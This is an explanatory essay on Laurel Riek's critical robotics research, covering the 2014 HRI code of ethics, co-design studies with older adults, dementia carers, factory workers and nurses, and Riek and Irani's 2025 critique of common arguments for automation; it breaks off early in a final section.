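# Laurel Riek's critical robotics: power, disability and who robots harm

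## Who Laurel Riek is, and the 2014 code of ethics

Laurel Riek is a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who builds robots for hospitals and for disabled people at home. Riek also criticizes this kind of work, arguing that much of robotics serves employers and engineers better than the people it is supposed to help. Riek's field is human-robot interaction (HRI), which studies and designs how people and robots deal with each other. Its main annual conference has the same name. Riek wrote most of the criticism with others, including the philosopher Don Howard, the HRI researcher Hee Rin Lee and, for a 2025 paper on automation, Lilly Irani.

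Riek criticizes robotics from well inside the field. UC San Diego's faculty profile, *Laurel D. Riek*, lists a joint appointment in emergency medicine, the directorship of the Healthcare Robotics Lab and a term as general co-chair of the HRI conference in 2023. Riek's funders include the research offices of the US Air Force and Navy. Before earning a doctorate at Cambridge, Riek spent eight years as an engineer at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Riek also still builds robots. *Puppy Bots and Bot Tour Guides* (Patringenaru, 2026) describes a class Riek taught that spring, in which students programmed one robot to behave like a puppy and another to show visitors around a floor of an engineering building.

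CARMEN, a small tabletop robot, is typical of what the lab makes. It teaches people with mild cognitive impairment, a stage between ordinary ageing and dementia, habits that compensate for memory loss, such as always leaving the keys in the same place. Riek's team designed it with clinicians, people with the impairment and their care partners. It had to work without an expert present and with a poor internet connection. According to UC San Diego Today's *Meet CARMEN, a Robot That Helps People with Mild Cognitive Impairment*, three people with the impairment tried it at home for a week. All three found it easy to use and wanted more interaction with it, though one struggled to understand the activities. A trial this small can show that the robot works in a home, but not that it does much to help anyone's memory. The lab also designs low-cost telemedical robots for hospitals, which let emergency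 staff see patients from a safe distance.

Riek and the lab's students say they aim to centre the ideas of people whom technology design has historically excluded. They also try to avoid technosolutionism, which means treating a social or political problem as one that a device can solve. "One should not walk in with a technology hammer," Riek told Medical Xpress (2019). For example, an engineer may see a shortage of carers as a gap for a robot to fill, while a care worker may attribute it to low wages and long shifts.

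Some of Riek's own earlier writing also presents robots as a solution to shortages in care. Riek (2017), in *Healthcare Robotics*, pointed to the scarcity of health workers and the price of care at home (between $30,000 and $85,000 a year in US wages alone), and saw "an incredible opportunity for robotics technology to help fill care gaps". But the article's table of stakeholders ranks the people with the most at stake above those who control the money. Patients, clinicians and family carers are primary stakeholders. Hospital administrators, who may buy the robots, are secondary, and insurers, who decide what to reimburse, are tertiary.

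Riek had also raised earlier doubts about the evidence for therapy robots. In *Robotics Technology in Mental Health Care* (2015), Riek told clinicians about a trial with 127 stroke patients that found no significant difference between robot-assisted and more conventional therapy. Riek also passed on anecdotes of rehabilitation robots so hard to use that therapists left them in closets, and worried that clinics would drop effective treatments for robots that might not work.

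### One wheelchair, two models of disability

Assistive robots are meant to help people, often disabled or older people, with physical, cognitive or social tasks. What counts as help depends on how one defines disability, and two models have dominated that debate. In the medical model, as *Definition drives design* (2022) describes it, disability is an attribute of a person, usually caused by illness or injury, that healthcare should fix. Much disability policy and medical practice still uses this definition. In the social model, people are disabled largely by inaccessible surroundings and unequal power.

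Under the medical model of disability, the problem is that a person cannot climb steps. A stair-climbing wheelchair compensates for that, and its engineers can measure their success in steps climbed. Under the social model, the problem is the steps, along with whoever put up a building without a ramp and whoever lets it stay that way. The chair changes none of this. It shifts the burden of access from the building's owner to the wheelchair user, and it does nothing for the next person who arrives in an ordinary chair. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) take the social model's view in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*. They call such wheelchairs "impressive but impractical" and object that inaccessible spaces stay inaccessible.

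That seems hasty. Someone who has to get into an old building next Tuesday may well want the chair, whatever they think about ramps. Both models have had critics for decades. The World Health Organization's classification of disability combines them. As *Assistive Robots and Reasonable Work Assignment Reduce Perceived Stigma* (2026) explains, the classification separates a person's intrinsic capacity from their performance, meaning what they can do in a given setting. A ramp and a climbing chair can both improve performance, so the choice between them depends on what each costs, how often it breaks down and who has to live with the result.

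Tufts University's *HRI Accessibility Lecture and Activity* draws a related distinction between assistive and accessible technology. Assistive technology, such as a wheelchair that climbs curbs, addresses disabled users directly and can be closer to the view that the problem lies in the individual. The example of accessible technology is a robot that speaks its words and shows them on a screen, so that deaf and hearing people can use the same machine.

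### Where the name "critical robotics" comes from

Critical robotics is research that questions the purposes, assumptions and social effects of robots as well as their performance. Serholt, Ljungblad and Ní Bhroin (2021), in *Introduction*, trace the name to a workshop in Oslo in September 2018, which grew out of a research group at the University of Gothenburg. The group's members felt that their field took for granted that social robots were a solution to all sorts of societal problems. The workshop invitation, which survives as ISPR's *Call* (2018), asked researchers to compare robotic solutions with alternatives, and to consider what governments might come to expect of robots because researchers kept proposing them. One of its suggested topics was "user empowerment (versus obliged use?)".

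At the workshop, participants described the HRI research they would like to see, compared it with current research, and worked backwards to the steps in between. Ljungblad, Ni Bhroin and colleagues recall in *Is there a need for critical robotics research?* that the organisers had framed the workshop as a critique of solutionism. It also produced much practical advice. Researchers should report their failures, study how people already do a job before proposing a robot for it, and recruit a wider range of participants. Ljungblad and colleagues also concede that artists had been doing critical work on robots for more than a century.

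A special issue of *AI & Society* followed, and several of its twelve articles bear directly on care robots. Burema found that HRI researchers tend to portray older adults as dependent and fragile, and so as a burden that a robot could relieve. Maibaum and co-authors argued that engineers break care down into tasks because tasks make well-defined technical problems, and that care becomes more mechanical as a result. In their introduction, Serholt and colleagues add that if the intended users join a project only once a robot exists, they have no chance to say that the designers have misunderstood the problem. Ljungblad and Gamboa (2024), in *Critical Perspectives in Human-Robot Interaction Design*, go further and allow for "undesigning", the idea that the right response is sometimes to remove a technology or leave it out.

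Riek uses a different label, "critical health technology design", for the lab's work on the social model of disability, the autonomy of people with dementia, and how to plan for a robot's departure. The closest link to wider critical work in robotics is *Robots for Social Good* (2019), a workshop on critical design at the HRI conference, which Hee Rin Lee led while a postdoctoral researcher in San Diego. "Critical robotics" is therefore a fair description of Riek's work, but the term belongs to Ljungblad, Serholt and their collaborators.

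### The code

Four years before the Oslo workshop, Riek was at the University of Notre Dame and took up the ethics of robots with Howard, who taught philosophy there. In a ten-page paper, *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, Riek and Howard (2014) proposed rules for everyone who designs, studies or sells robots that interact with people. They presented the paper in Miami that April, on a panel about robots and social justice. In June, the roboticist AJung Moon interviewed Riek about the motives behind the paper for the podcast episode *A Code of Ethics for HRI Practitioners with Laurel Riek* (Moon, 2014).

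Riek and Howard wrote the code mainly because there was little ethical oversight of robotics. Some researchers must submit their studies to an institutional review board, a committee that protects human subjects, but Riek and Howard thought that even a thorough board could leave researchers unaware of problems specific to robots. Companies could sell most consumer robots in the United States with little or no ethical review. Riek and Howard also wanted to move away from robot dystopias like *Terminator*, which they thought distracted people from more mundane but more important problems.

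Many of those problems concern vulnerable people. A child with autism or an older person may grow attached to a therapy robot, then lose it when the project ends, perhaps ending up worse off than before it came. Riek and Howard want researchers to plan for that ending. They suggest switching off a robot's video monitors while it bathes someone, and they want rules about touch like those that human carers learn in training. They doubt that consent means much when a customer can get a service only by talking to a robot salesperson, and conclude that responsibility for managing the risk shifts to the people who make and deploy the robot. They are also wary of the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act by itself.

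The code's central paragraph, called the Prime Directive, requires respect for people, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity. It also gives anyone who deals with a robot all the rights they would ordinarily have in dealing with another human being. A robot should show people at least as much respect as a human would, "to the extent feasible".

The code then lists fifteen principles. Those on dignity require practitioners to always respect people's emotional needs and physical and psychological frailty, and to protect privacy as far as the design reasonably allows. Others call for predictable behaviour, a kill switch, informed consent, and decision paths that a court could reconstruct after an accident. Another permits a humanlike body only where the robot's purpose needs one. The last is that designers should "avoid racist, sexist, and ableist morphologies and behaviors"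 (a robot's morphology is its physical form).

To support the first two of those adjectives, Riek and Howard cite the debate over highly feminised robots in Japan and observe that nearly all humanlike robots have Asian or Caucasian features "for no discernible reason". Ableism, meaning prejudice and discrimination against disabled people, is mentioned only in the principle itself, with no example of what an ableist robot would look like. Elsewhere in the paper, Riek and Howard describe disabled people who use assistive robots as "a vulnerable and dependent population". The phrase is meant to protect them, but it is uncomfortably close to the portrayal of older people that Burema later objected to.

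Riek reprinted the code word for word in the 2015 chapter for mental health professionals and reported that a follow-up workshop would soon produce a consensus document.

The code does not reach very far beyond the individual practitioner. Riek and Howard define their audience as researchers, designers, engineers, product managers and marketers, and of these the product manager is the closest to an employer. They would like professional associations to endorse the code, which might have given it some institutional weight. But no principle covers what a company owes an engineer who objects to a project, or what a hospital owes the staff whose work a robot will change. The code also places no duties on funders. The only funder mentioned in the paper is a British research council, which Riek and Howard cite for its rule that users should be able to "lift the curtain" on a Wizard of Oz robot.

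The code also has no principle on declining to build a robot. Five of its fifteen principles, including those on privacy, consent and the kill switch, refer to "reasonable design objectives", which somebody has usually settled before anyone applies the code. An engineer can use it to ask whether a bathing robot needs a camera, but not whether the bathing needs a robot. A determined reader could cite the word "reasonable", or the respect for autonomy in the Prime Directive, to argue that some robots should not exist, but Riek and Howard do not make that argument. The stair-climbing wheelchair would meet the code without much trouble if it had a status light and a stop button and moved predictably, since none of the principles addresses the missing ramp.

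Some of this was deliberate. Riek and Howard wanted attention to ethics to start among practitioners, and did not want to give the impression that ethicists should tell engineers what to do. They also argued that a culture of ethical awareness would benefit HRI research and marketing and help the public accept the products. This was probably a sensible way to get engineers to read a code of ethics in 2014, and professional codes usually address members of the profession. Still, an engineer could follow this code fully and spend five years on a robot that its intended users never wanted, because an employer or funder had already decided what the robot was for.

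## What older people, carers and workers said about robots, 2018 to 2023

Starting in 2018, Riek and several co-authors asked older people, relatives of people with dementia, assembly workers and nurses what a robot should be for before anyone had built it. Much earlier research on robots for older people had been about acceptance. Researchers who already had a robot studied what it should look like, how sociable it should seem and even how to market it.

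### Ageing as more than loss

In *Reframing Assistive Robots to Promote Successful Aging* (2018), Hee Rin Lee and Riek objected to the deficit model of ageing, which treats growing old as a series of losses and therefore as a problem to fix. A designer who works from that model looks for a loss, such as loss of memory or balance, and builds a robot to make up for it. The deficit model is close to the medical model of disability, and Lee and Riek drew on the social model of disability to argue against it.

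Nine older adults and five specialists in ageing (three geriatricians, a gerontologist and an epidemiologist) took part in the study. They illustrated what ageing meant to them and suggested robots that might help. All fourteen thought disability mattered, but only as one part of getting older. They also stressed autonomy and resilience. A robot that supports someone's autonomy may differ considerably from one that compensates for a loss. For example, a person at risk of falling might want help getting out to see friends more than a machine that watches them at home, even though going out makes a fall more likely.

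Fourteen people, five of whom study ageing professionally, cannot represent older adults in general. The phrase "successful ageing" also implies that some people fail at it. An 85-year-old with advanced Parkinson's disease who wants a machine to steady a spoon has a deficit and wants help with it. It would be a pity if designers became too wary of the deficit model to build that machine.

Lee and Riek (2023), in *Designing Robots for Aging*, moved further from treating aging as loss by focusing on wisdom. Gerontologists had only recently begun to study wisdom empirically, and it is one of the few qualities that people expect to grow with age. A designer who starts from wisdom has to think of an older person as someone with advice to give, and perhaps of a robot that helps them give it. Because a wise person may still need help climbing stairs, the idea is more useful for countering stereotypes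 than for specifying what a robot should do.

### Dementia and the robot as "bad guy"

Unpaid relatives provide about three quarters of the care that people with dementia receive. In the six-month project behind *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow* (2019), Moharana, Panduro and colleagues, including Lee and Riek, set out to design robots with these relatives. Before running any workshops, they sat in on weekly support groups, observed memory care centres and interviewed five social workers.

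Thirteen family carers took part in the workshops. Eleven were women, ten were looking after a husband or wife, and their average age was 70. They picked a card describing a familiar difficulty, such as stopping someone from driving, and talked about how they dealt with it. Then they built a model robot from pre-cut foam shapes and chose what it would do. The workshops produced ten robots, including one designed by three nursing students.

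Half of the ten robots were mainly for coping with repetition. One carer, Linda, said that her mother could ask where they were going more than twenty times in a ten-minute car ride. Judy designed a robot jukebox because her husband could no longer work the one at home, and they had always danced to it. Nancy wanted a robot that would step in when her husband spoke angrily to her and remind her that the cause was his dementia, not her care. Nancy's robot is for the carer, so a team that had set out only to improve a patient's memory would probably not have thought of it.

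Some carers also wanted a robot to be the "bad guy". Kenneth's wife had dementia, cancer and diabetes. Popsicles were the only food she enjoyed, and she wanted more than ten a day. Kenneth imagined a robot that would bring her two, then firmly tell her to wait until tomorrow, so he would not have to argue with her. Sandra wanted a robot that used the voice of the family member's doctor when it gave out pills.

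It is easy to sympathise with Kenneth, and having a robot refuse his wife the popsicle may spare his feelings. But she did not take part in the workshop, and the robot would still overrule her about one of her few remaining pleasures. This is paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good.

Relying on carers also affects what the study can show. It found that carers expected people with dementia to trust robots that resemble people they know. Moharana and colleagues report this as a finding about people with dementia, but the robots were foam models and the designers were relatives and students. Their table of the ten designs hardly supports their conclusion that carers wanted a robot to stay in the background in early dementia and come to the foreground later, when it could take over some of the conversation. Both robots for early dementia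 are in the foreground, but only one of the two designed purely for the later stage is.

Two years later, Riek and four members of the lab returned to the popsicle example in *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi et al., 2021), a conceptual paper about robots that learn the habits and preferences of a person with dementia. The paper has no new participants, and it repeats the carers' expectation about trust as if it were a finding about people with dementia. But it treats Kenneth's solution much more critically.

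If the person with dementia always makes the final decision, a robot has to let her climb on a wobbly chair to reach a cupboard. But a robot that can overrule her may end up restraining people, which Kubota and colleagues, quoting Sharkey and Sharkey, call "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". They see more promise in a robot that explains why she should wait, or distracts her with something else she likes. They admit that distraction also restricts her autonomy, and a robot with detailed information about her will be better at distracting her.

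Personalising a robot carries risks whether it succeeds or fails. A robot that misjudges someone may miss their pain or agitation, partly because some face-analysis software is much less accurate for older people with dementia than for other older people. If the robot judges them well, it may become better company than their visitors, and carers may leave them alone with it for longer. It could also sell them things. Kubota and colleagues imagine a trusted robot asking for a credit card number to pay for a sponsor's meal kit. They argue for all these risks from earlier research and examples, so the paper does not show how often any of them would occur.

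Kubota and colleagues recommend that a robot ask for consent repeatedly as it learns about someone, and that signs of distress count as withdrawal. Families can also follow wishes the person recorded earlier, or decide on the person's behalf, but the researchers found no standard procedure for any of this.

Later research included both members of a couple. *Reimagining Robots for Dementia* describes work with a dementia advocacy organisation that treated couples as partners who care for each other, and recommends robots that communicate slowly. Hsu and colleagues (2025) caution that designers who assume one kind of care relationship will miss others. Engineers continued to do the programming themselves. As late as 2025, Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues wrote in *PODER* that they knew of no project that had included people with mild cognitive impairment in programming robots.

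### The best job in the factory

In factories, the people who buy a robot rarely work beside it. Welfare, Hallowell, Riek and colleagues interviewed fifty assembly workers at a large US plant for *Consider the Human Work Experience when Integrating Robotics in the Workplace* (2019). Nearly all the work there was still manual, and the plant hardly used its one collaborative robot.

Managers told the researchers that their biggest problem was getting raw materials to the line. Delays by the "water spiders", who carry them there by hand, were holding up production. But water spider was the most coveted job in the factory, because it let people walk around, talk to colleagues, vary their tasks and decide how to do them. Workers were much happier for a robot to move the large pallets of sheet metal, which is dangerous work.

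A robotics company that spoke only to the managers would have automated the best job in the building, that of the water spiders, who deliver materials to the assembly workers. Whether the plant should have automated it is less clear, because late materials also interrupt the assembly workers, who named feeling rushed as one of the worst parts of their work. A robot could have helped them but left the water spiders worse off. Hiring another water spider might have helped both groups.

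More than half of the workers brought up job losses, and many thought that robots benefited the company rather than its employees. Welfare and colleagues' first recommendation was "Augment, don't automate", meaning that machines should help workers do their jobs rather than replace them. The researchers said that the workers they interviewed directly supported this idea. Riek later became more sceptical of what augmentation could achieve, and in 2025 she and Irani set out in *The Future Is Rosie?* to refute the claim that it prevents displacement.

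The interviews averaged eight and a half minutes, with a limit of ten. Welfare and colleagues put the total at 21 hours, but fifty interviews of that length come to about seven. Only one researcher analysed all of them. The employer chose who took part, which may explain some of the workers' praise for management but makes their open worry about job losses more credible.

Nurses are often the first to notice a doctor's error, but they risk punishment for pointing it out. For *Coordinating Clinical Teams* (2019), Taylor, Lee, Kubota and Riek spent three months interviewing nurses from five US hospitals about how a robot might help. The nurses imagined a robot that could act as a neutral third party and "stop the line", which means halting unsafe work. If a doctor skipped a safety checklist or contaminated the sterile area around a patient, the robot would report it so that the nurse would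 not have to. They also wanted a robotic crash cart (the trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment) that would drive itself to the bedside, open its own drawers and talk the team through a resuscitation.

The nurses' robot, like Kenneth's, would deliver bad news so that a person does not have to. If it works, it is easier to defend than Kenneth's, because the nurses would be using a robot's authority on someone with more power than they have, while Kenneth would be using it on someone with less power than he has.

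There are reasons to doubt that a robot would help nurses speak up. Taylor and colleagues note that hospitals already have checklists for this purpose, and that senior clinicians have been particularly critical of them. They hoped that the "cool factor" of robots might help, but doctors who ignore checklists could also ignore robots. A hospital that punishes nurses for speaking up could also decide what the robot reports, or search its recordings for the nurses' own mistakes. And some of the research that Taylor and colleagues cite attributes nurses' weak position to budget cuts and thinner staffing since the 1990s, which a robot would not reverse.

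Researchers later built the crash cart. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes three remote-controlled versions, one of which the team tried at a medical training event. The newest uses drawer lights, speech and alerts to recommend supplies and remind staff of tasks. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Taylor and Lee, have also run sessions with a crash cart robot, aiming to reduce errors when staff fetch supplies. These carts may well be useful, but people need less courage to remind a team where the adrenaline is than to tell a surgeon to stop.

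### Taking the robot away

People will lose even a robot they want at some point. The trial may end, the manufacturer may go out of business, or a person's dementia may progress until reminders that used to help only cause frustration. In their 2014 code, Riek and Howard asked researchers to plan for a robot's departure. Elin Björling and Riek devoted a 2022 We Robot conference paper to the subject, *Designing for Exit*, which treats the end of a robot's use as part of its design.

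Kubota and colleagues share the code's worry about attachment, and add that the benefits of the therapy may end when the robot is taken away. A person with dementia may not remember why it was taken. The risk grows with the robot's success. People who tested CARMEN at home wanted more of it, which is encouraging for its designers but could make the robot harder to take away.

A robot may stop working after someone buys it, because many depend on their maker's servers. According to *Towards Sustainable IoT* (2022), the original models of Jibo, a social robot for the home, no longer did anything useful for their owners, although a buyer had acquired the rights and planned to revive it for education and healthcare. The maker of the Aether speaker handled its discontinuation better, releasing a final software update that let people keep using it as a basic Bluetooth speaker. A care robot could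 similarly keep giving simple reminders without a connection. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* argues for exit protocols and describes owners who tried to rescue abandoned machines through reverse engineering, often without documentation. Workplaces can lose robots too. Nurses told Proof News that hospitals had brought in Moxi delivery robots to ease staffing problems and then had to withdraw them.

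Planning for the robot's removal has to start before it arrives. The user and the family need to know how long it will stay, who will pay for repairs after the grant runs out, and what will happen to the recordings it makes in their home. Someone also has to take over its work. If a robot has been reminding a man to take his heart pills, he needs another reminder from the day it leaves. Ongoing consent makes this planning more urgent, because if distress counts as a refusal, someone must be ready to remove the robot at short notice.

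Designers can also change how a robot shuts down. People tend to read intentions and feelings into a robot's movements, and *It was Tragic* (2025) describes an experiment comparing a standard turn-off with a specially designed one. A gentler shutdown might reduce distress, but it could also strengthen the impression that something has died.

Supporting every prototype for years costs money, so a lab that had to do it would run fewer trials, and some useful robots might never get tested. A short trial with a clear end date and a promise to help with the transition seems a fair compromise, at least where the person doesn't depend on the robot.

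### What small studies can show

Fourteen people in one study and thirteen in another are a poor basis for deciding what to build if the question is what most users want. Welfare and colleagues stopped interviewing when they no longer heard anything new, which is a sensible way to collect the range of opinions in a factory but does not show how common each one is. That would take a survey of a representative sample. *Personal Narratives in Technology Design* draws on a year of design work with 28 older adults, which is long enough to get to know them well, but 28 people are still too few to show how common their views are.

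A workshop also can't show that a robot would help. Kenneth's robot might spare him a daily argument, or his wife might get angry with both of them. To find out, researchers would have to put working robots in some homes and compare them over months with similar homes that had none. They would also have to ask his wife how she felt about it, as far as she could tell them. Long-term evidence is still scarce. Berlinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Building a Companion* that there are no longitudinal datasets on how older adults or their carers use AI tools.

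A small study can show that an assumption is unsafe. Interviews at one factory showed that managers can be wrong about which job their workers would be glad to lose, and hundreds more interviews there would have added little to that point. Another plant may be different, but anyone about to buy a delivery robot now has a good reason to ask the people who do the delivering, which costs little compared with buying the wrong robot.

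The harder problem is who took part in these studies and what the researchers asked them to do. The carers who sought out support groups were predominantly white, and Latino carers tended to stay away. The workshops began with an introduction to existing robots and gadgets and ended with a model of a new one. Participants could therefore say a great deal about what a robot should be for, but they had no obvious way to say that they would rather have something else. Before the workshops, Moharana and colleagues had listed the needs they kept hearing about, including physical help from other people so that carers could get a break. The workshops had to be short because the carers could come only when someone else could look after their relative.

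## The 2025 case against five arguments for automation

Riek and Irani presented *The Future Is Rosie?* in 2025 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Irani is a social scientist and organiser who also trained in computer science. The paper sets out to refute five reassurances that the two say they often hear from other technologists when workers worry about losing their jobs to robots. These are that robots take jobs nobody wants, that labour shortages make robots necessary, that machines will augment workers instead of replacing them, that automation will create new and better jobs, and that it will give everyone more leisure.

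Riek and Irani describe their paper as, in a sense, a "motivated literature review". They modelled it on inoculation, a technique in which union organisers present a familiar idea that favours the powerful, along with the evidence against it. A review like this can use a few good counterexamples to show that an argument fails as a general rule, but it can't show how often robots harm workers, because Riek and Irani looked for evidence on one side. A systematic review is more useful for that, such as the one in Krzywdzinski's *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens* (2026), which covers research from 2000 to 2024.

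Riek and Irani focus their claims mainly on North America, where companies have the money to gamble on automation and unions have struggled to restrain them. But several of their best examples come from Japan and Germany.

### Jobs nobody wants

Roboticists often justify their work by pointing to "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs. The argument is strongest where the work maims or poisons people, and Riek and Irani accept it for cleaning up toxic waste and clearing landmines. For other jobs, they reply that employers often make the work dull or dirty. Looking after an older person can be safe and satisfying if the carer has proper equipment, enough time and decent pay. They also cite research showing that gravediggers, sanitation workers and oil rig workers usually view themselves positively.

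In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) checked how carefully roboticists use that phrase. Of 919 publications from 1980 to 2024 that mentioned it, only 2.7% defined any of the three words and 8.7% named a specific job. The most common examples were pilots, soldiers and farmers, though many people want to be pilots. Nakajima and colleagues, who work at a robotics institute, would still keep the phrase as a starting point, as long as engineers ask workers what they think. They also warn that official records may miss up to 70% of injuries at work, so some jobs are more dangerous than they look.

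Riek and Irani conclude that the people who do a job are the best judges of it. The fact that factory workers coveted the "water spider" job supports this conclusion. But asking only current workers misses the people who hated the job and left, who may be the ones who would have welcomed a robot.

### Labour shortages

The shortage argument is most convincing in a country like Japan, where the population is ageing and a nursing home that raises wages may take staff from another employer that needs them. Riek used a version of the argument in 2017, when writing about gaps in healthcare.

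Riek and Irani argue that worker shortages rarely have technological causes. They cite the UC Berkeley Labor Center, which traces understaffing in public services to low property and commercial taxes. Small budgets lead to heavy workloads and compulsory overtime, which drive more workers out. Teachers leave because of burnout and pay that does not cover the cost of living. Low reimbursement rates keep mental health counsellors scarce. Companies have offered chatbots instead, and some of these encouraged people with eating disorders to starve themselves. Riek and Irani add that higher wages for carers face more political opposition than technological solutions do.

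Employers who say they can't find staff often mean they can't find staff at the wage they offer, and anyone proposing a robot should have to say what a pay rise would achieve for the same money. But bad conditions also include physical strain. If carers quit because lifting people has injured their backs, a machine that does the lifting improves their conditions and could help keep them in the job.

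### Augmentation

The Computing Community Consortium's *Robotics Enabling the Workforce* (2020) makes the optimistic case for augmentation, that people and robots can do more together than either could alone.

Riek and Irani's main counterexamples involve software. Human resources staff at the bank JP Morgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise worked closely for a year with AI tools meant to help them, and unwittingly automated key parts of their own jobs. Riek and Irani take both cases from the management scholars Raisch and Krakowski, who argue that augmentation and automation cannot easily be separated. Riek and Irani do not say whether anyone was dismissed, and losing part of a job may be harmless or even welcome. Still, a company that promises only to augment its staff can change its mind once they have trained the tool. One possible reason, from Constantinides and Quercia's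 *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025), is that the rewards for cutting costs push AI patents towards replacing tasks.

The main example with a physical robot is Hug, which lifted residents in a Japanese nursing home. The anthropologist James Wright found that it ended up in a closet within days. Residents found it uncomfortable, and care workers felt it took away the most important part of their job, caring for people with their own hands. The case shows that the designers misunderstood the work, but it doesn't show that augmentation leads to job losses, because the robot went unused and replaced no workers.

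Care workers can also misjudge a robot. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), a review of Wright's book, argues that residents' reactions to Paro, a robotic seal, suggest it worked better than the staff or Wright thought.

*Boundary Crossings* (2019) describes three car-industry firms where robots working alongside people displaced, enhanced or expanded workers' agency, depending partly on how the workplace was organised. Robots can therefore augment workers, but an engineer who designs for this has little say over whether it lasts.

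### New and better jobs

Automation can create jobs as well as remove them, and some of the new ones may be safer and better paid. Riek and Irani reply that many of the new jobs consist of keeping the automation running. They use Astra Taylor's word "fauxtomation" for automation that looks autonomous but depends on hidden human work. At a self-checkout, for example, an attendant hurries between machines, entering override codes and cleaning the glass. Robots have "wranglers", who steer them or fix them when they break.

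In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe this happening in Seoul, where they spent more than 120 hours following delivery robots and interviewing the people around them. Human operators in casual clothes and face masks walked behind the robots with controllers, and hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders. Café staff had to carry food outside and load it, which delivery riders used to do themselves. If staff were slow to open the lid, the app kept beeping and then someone called them. Both districts they studied were state-supported test sites, so a mature service might need fewer operators, but even with better navigation, someone would still have to load the food.

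The robots in Amazon's warehouses work well enough to set the pace of work. Mobile shelves come to the workers, who wear devices that direct them where to go. Riek and Irani link this algorithmic pacing to high injury rates, and add that workers cannot learn to anticipate what comes next because the shelves keep moving.

Their more hopeful example comes from the journalist Simon Head, who compared machine shops in Germany and the United States. At the Treuhand workshop in Chemnitz, managers sent specifications to skilled machinists, who decided how to use the machines and had their work checked only just before shipment. At Caterpillar and John Deere, engineers specified the process in detail and machinists carried it out. When the material revealed a flaw in the design, the separation between engineers and machinists made it hard to fix. Head argues that Germany became a leader in precision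 machining while US quality suffered.

The comparison shows that advanced machinery is compatible with skilled, independent work. It is harder to say whether that independence made the products better, because the German machinists also had craft apprenticeships and strong unions. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) found that some companies believe involving workers improves productivity, but that little research has concretely shown this.

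### Leisure

Higher productivity can allow shorter working hours, and hours in industrial countries have fallen over the long run. Riek and Irani do not deny that possibility, but they argue that workers get the time saved only if they have the power to claim it, and that employers otherwise fill it with more work.

Riek and Irani's best evidence is from the home. When washing machines and refrigerators arrived, standards of cleanliness rose, so American women did not spend less time on housework. The warning fits the early decades of household appliances, but American women have since cut their housework considerably. The home is also an imperfect analogy for a factory, where the employer sets the standards and keeps the savings. Unions have tried to claim a share of those savings. Riek and Irani note that the United Auto Workers called for a shorter week to accompany automation, and Carscoops'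 *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026) reports that the union now wants a share of the gains from AI robots.

### Thirty years of job losses?

Riek and Irani's broadest economic claim is that "displacement effects" have outweighed "reinstatement effects" for the last 30 years. Displacement is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks, and reinstatement is the rise when new tasks appear for people. Automation also makes goods cheaper, which can increase demand for workers in the remaining tasks. Displacement can therefore exceed reinstatement while total employment grows, as it did in the United States over those decades. So the claim doesn't mean that robots have destroyed more jobs than they created, and it covers automation in general, including software.

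Evidence on industrial robots in the United States supports Riek and Irani. Nakajima and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of data from 1990 to 2007, which found that introducing robots may reduce the share of people with jobs, particularly among people without college degrees.

In Japanese nursing homes, by contrast, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* found that homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer. Staff focused more on tasks that need a human touch, and the homes used fewer restraints and their residents had fewer pressure ulcers. A newer working paper by Eggleston, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that robots made it easier to retain staff.

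These results are evidence against the claim that robots in care must replace carers, but they do not show that the new jobs are good ones. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*, homes with robots had between 3% and 8% more staff, and the whole increase was among non-regular employees. These homes also seemed to be better managed, which could explain part of the difference. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, used regional differences in robot subsidies to test whether robots caused such changes. They too found more staff on flexible contracts, but the monthly wages of regular nurses fell, which they think reflects a lighter burden of care, though nurses may see it as a pay cut. A Cato Institute research brief adds that robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

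Recent findings on AI and young workers concern software, so they provide little evidence about robots. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI caused the gap in the Stanford study, that result fits Riek and Irani's JP Morgan example better than their claims about robots.

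### The nurse and the robot

Riek's team recently took a prototype delivery robot into a busy North American hospital, after several years of designing it with clinicians. While the researchers were setting up, the first thing a nurse said to them was "Oh, you're here to take my job away." Other staff, including one wearing a pin that read "Trust Nurses, Not AI", then called the robot cute and took selfies with it.

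The slogan comes from National Nurses United, the largest nursing union in the United States, which has organised protests over AI at Kaiser Permanente and elsewhere. Much of the nurses' opposition is to software. In Coda Story, a nurse describes handing colleagues leaflets about an "ambient documentation" system, which the nurse feared would listen to patients and track staff. The nurses demanded a meeting with the hospital's chief AI officer, who told them the system was just a pilot.

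The nurse who greeted Riek's team made the remark before seeing the robot do anything, so it shows what at least one nurse expected from hospital management. Riek and Irani use it in much this way, arguing that pleasing a study's users is not enough when those users think the technology serves management.

Staff at some other hospitals have reacted similarly. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of hospital robots, found that staff hostility or scepticism, mostly due to fear of being replaced, limited the robots' use in 11 of the studies. In *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, nurses in Helsinki at first said they felt proud and privileged to take part in a robot trial. But their director of nursing described much of nurses' work as repetitive and unskilled, which might have worried them more than the robot did.

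### Too unreliable to use, but still a threat

Riek and Irani describe robots as brittle machines that end up in closets and as a danger to people's jobs. These claims seem to conflict, because employers should lose interest in robots that don't work.

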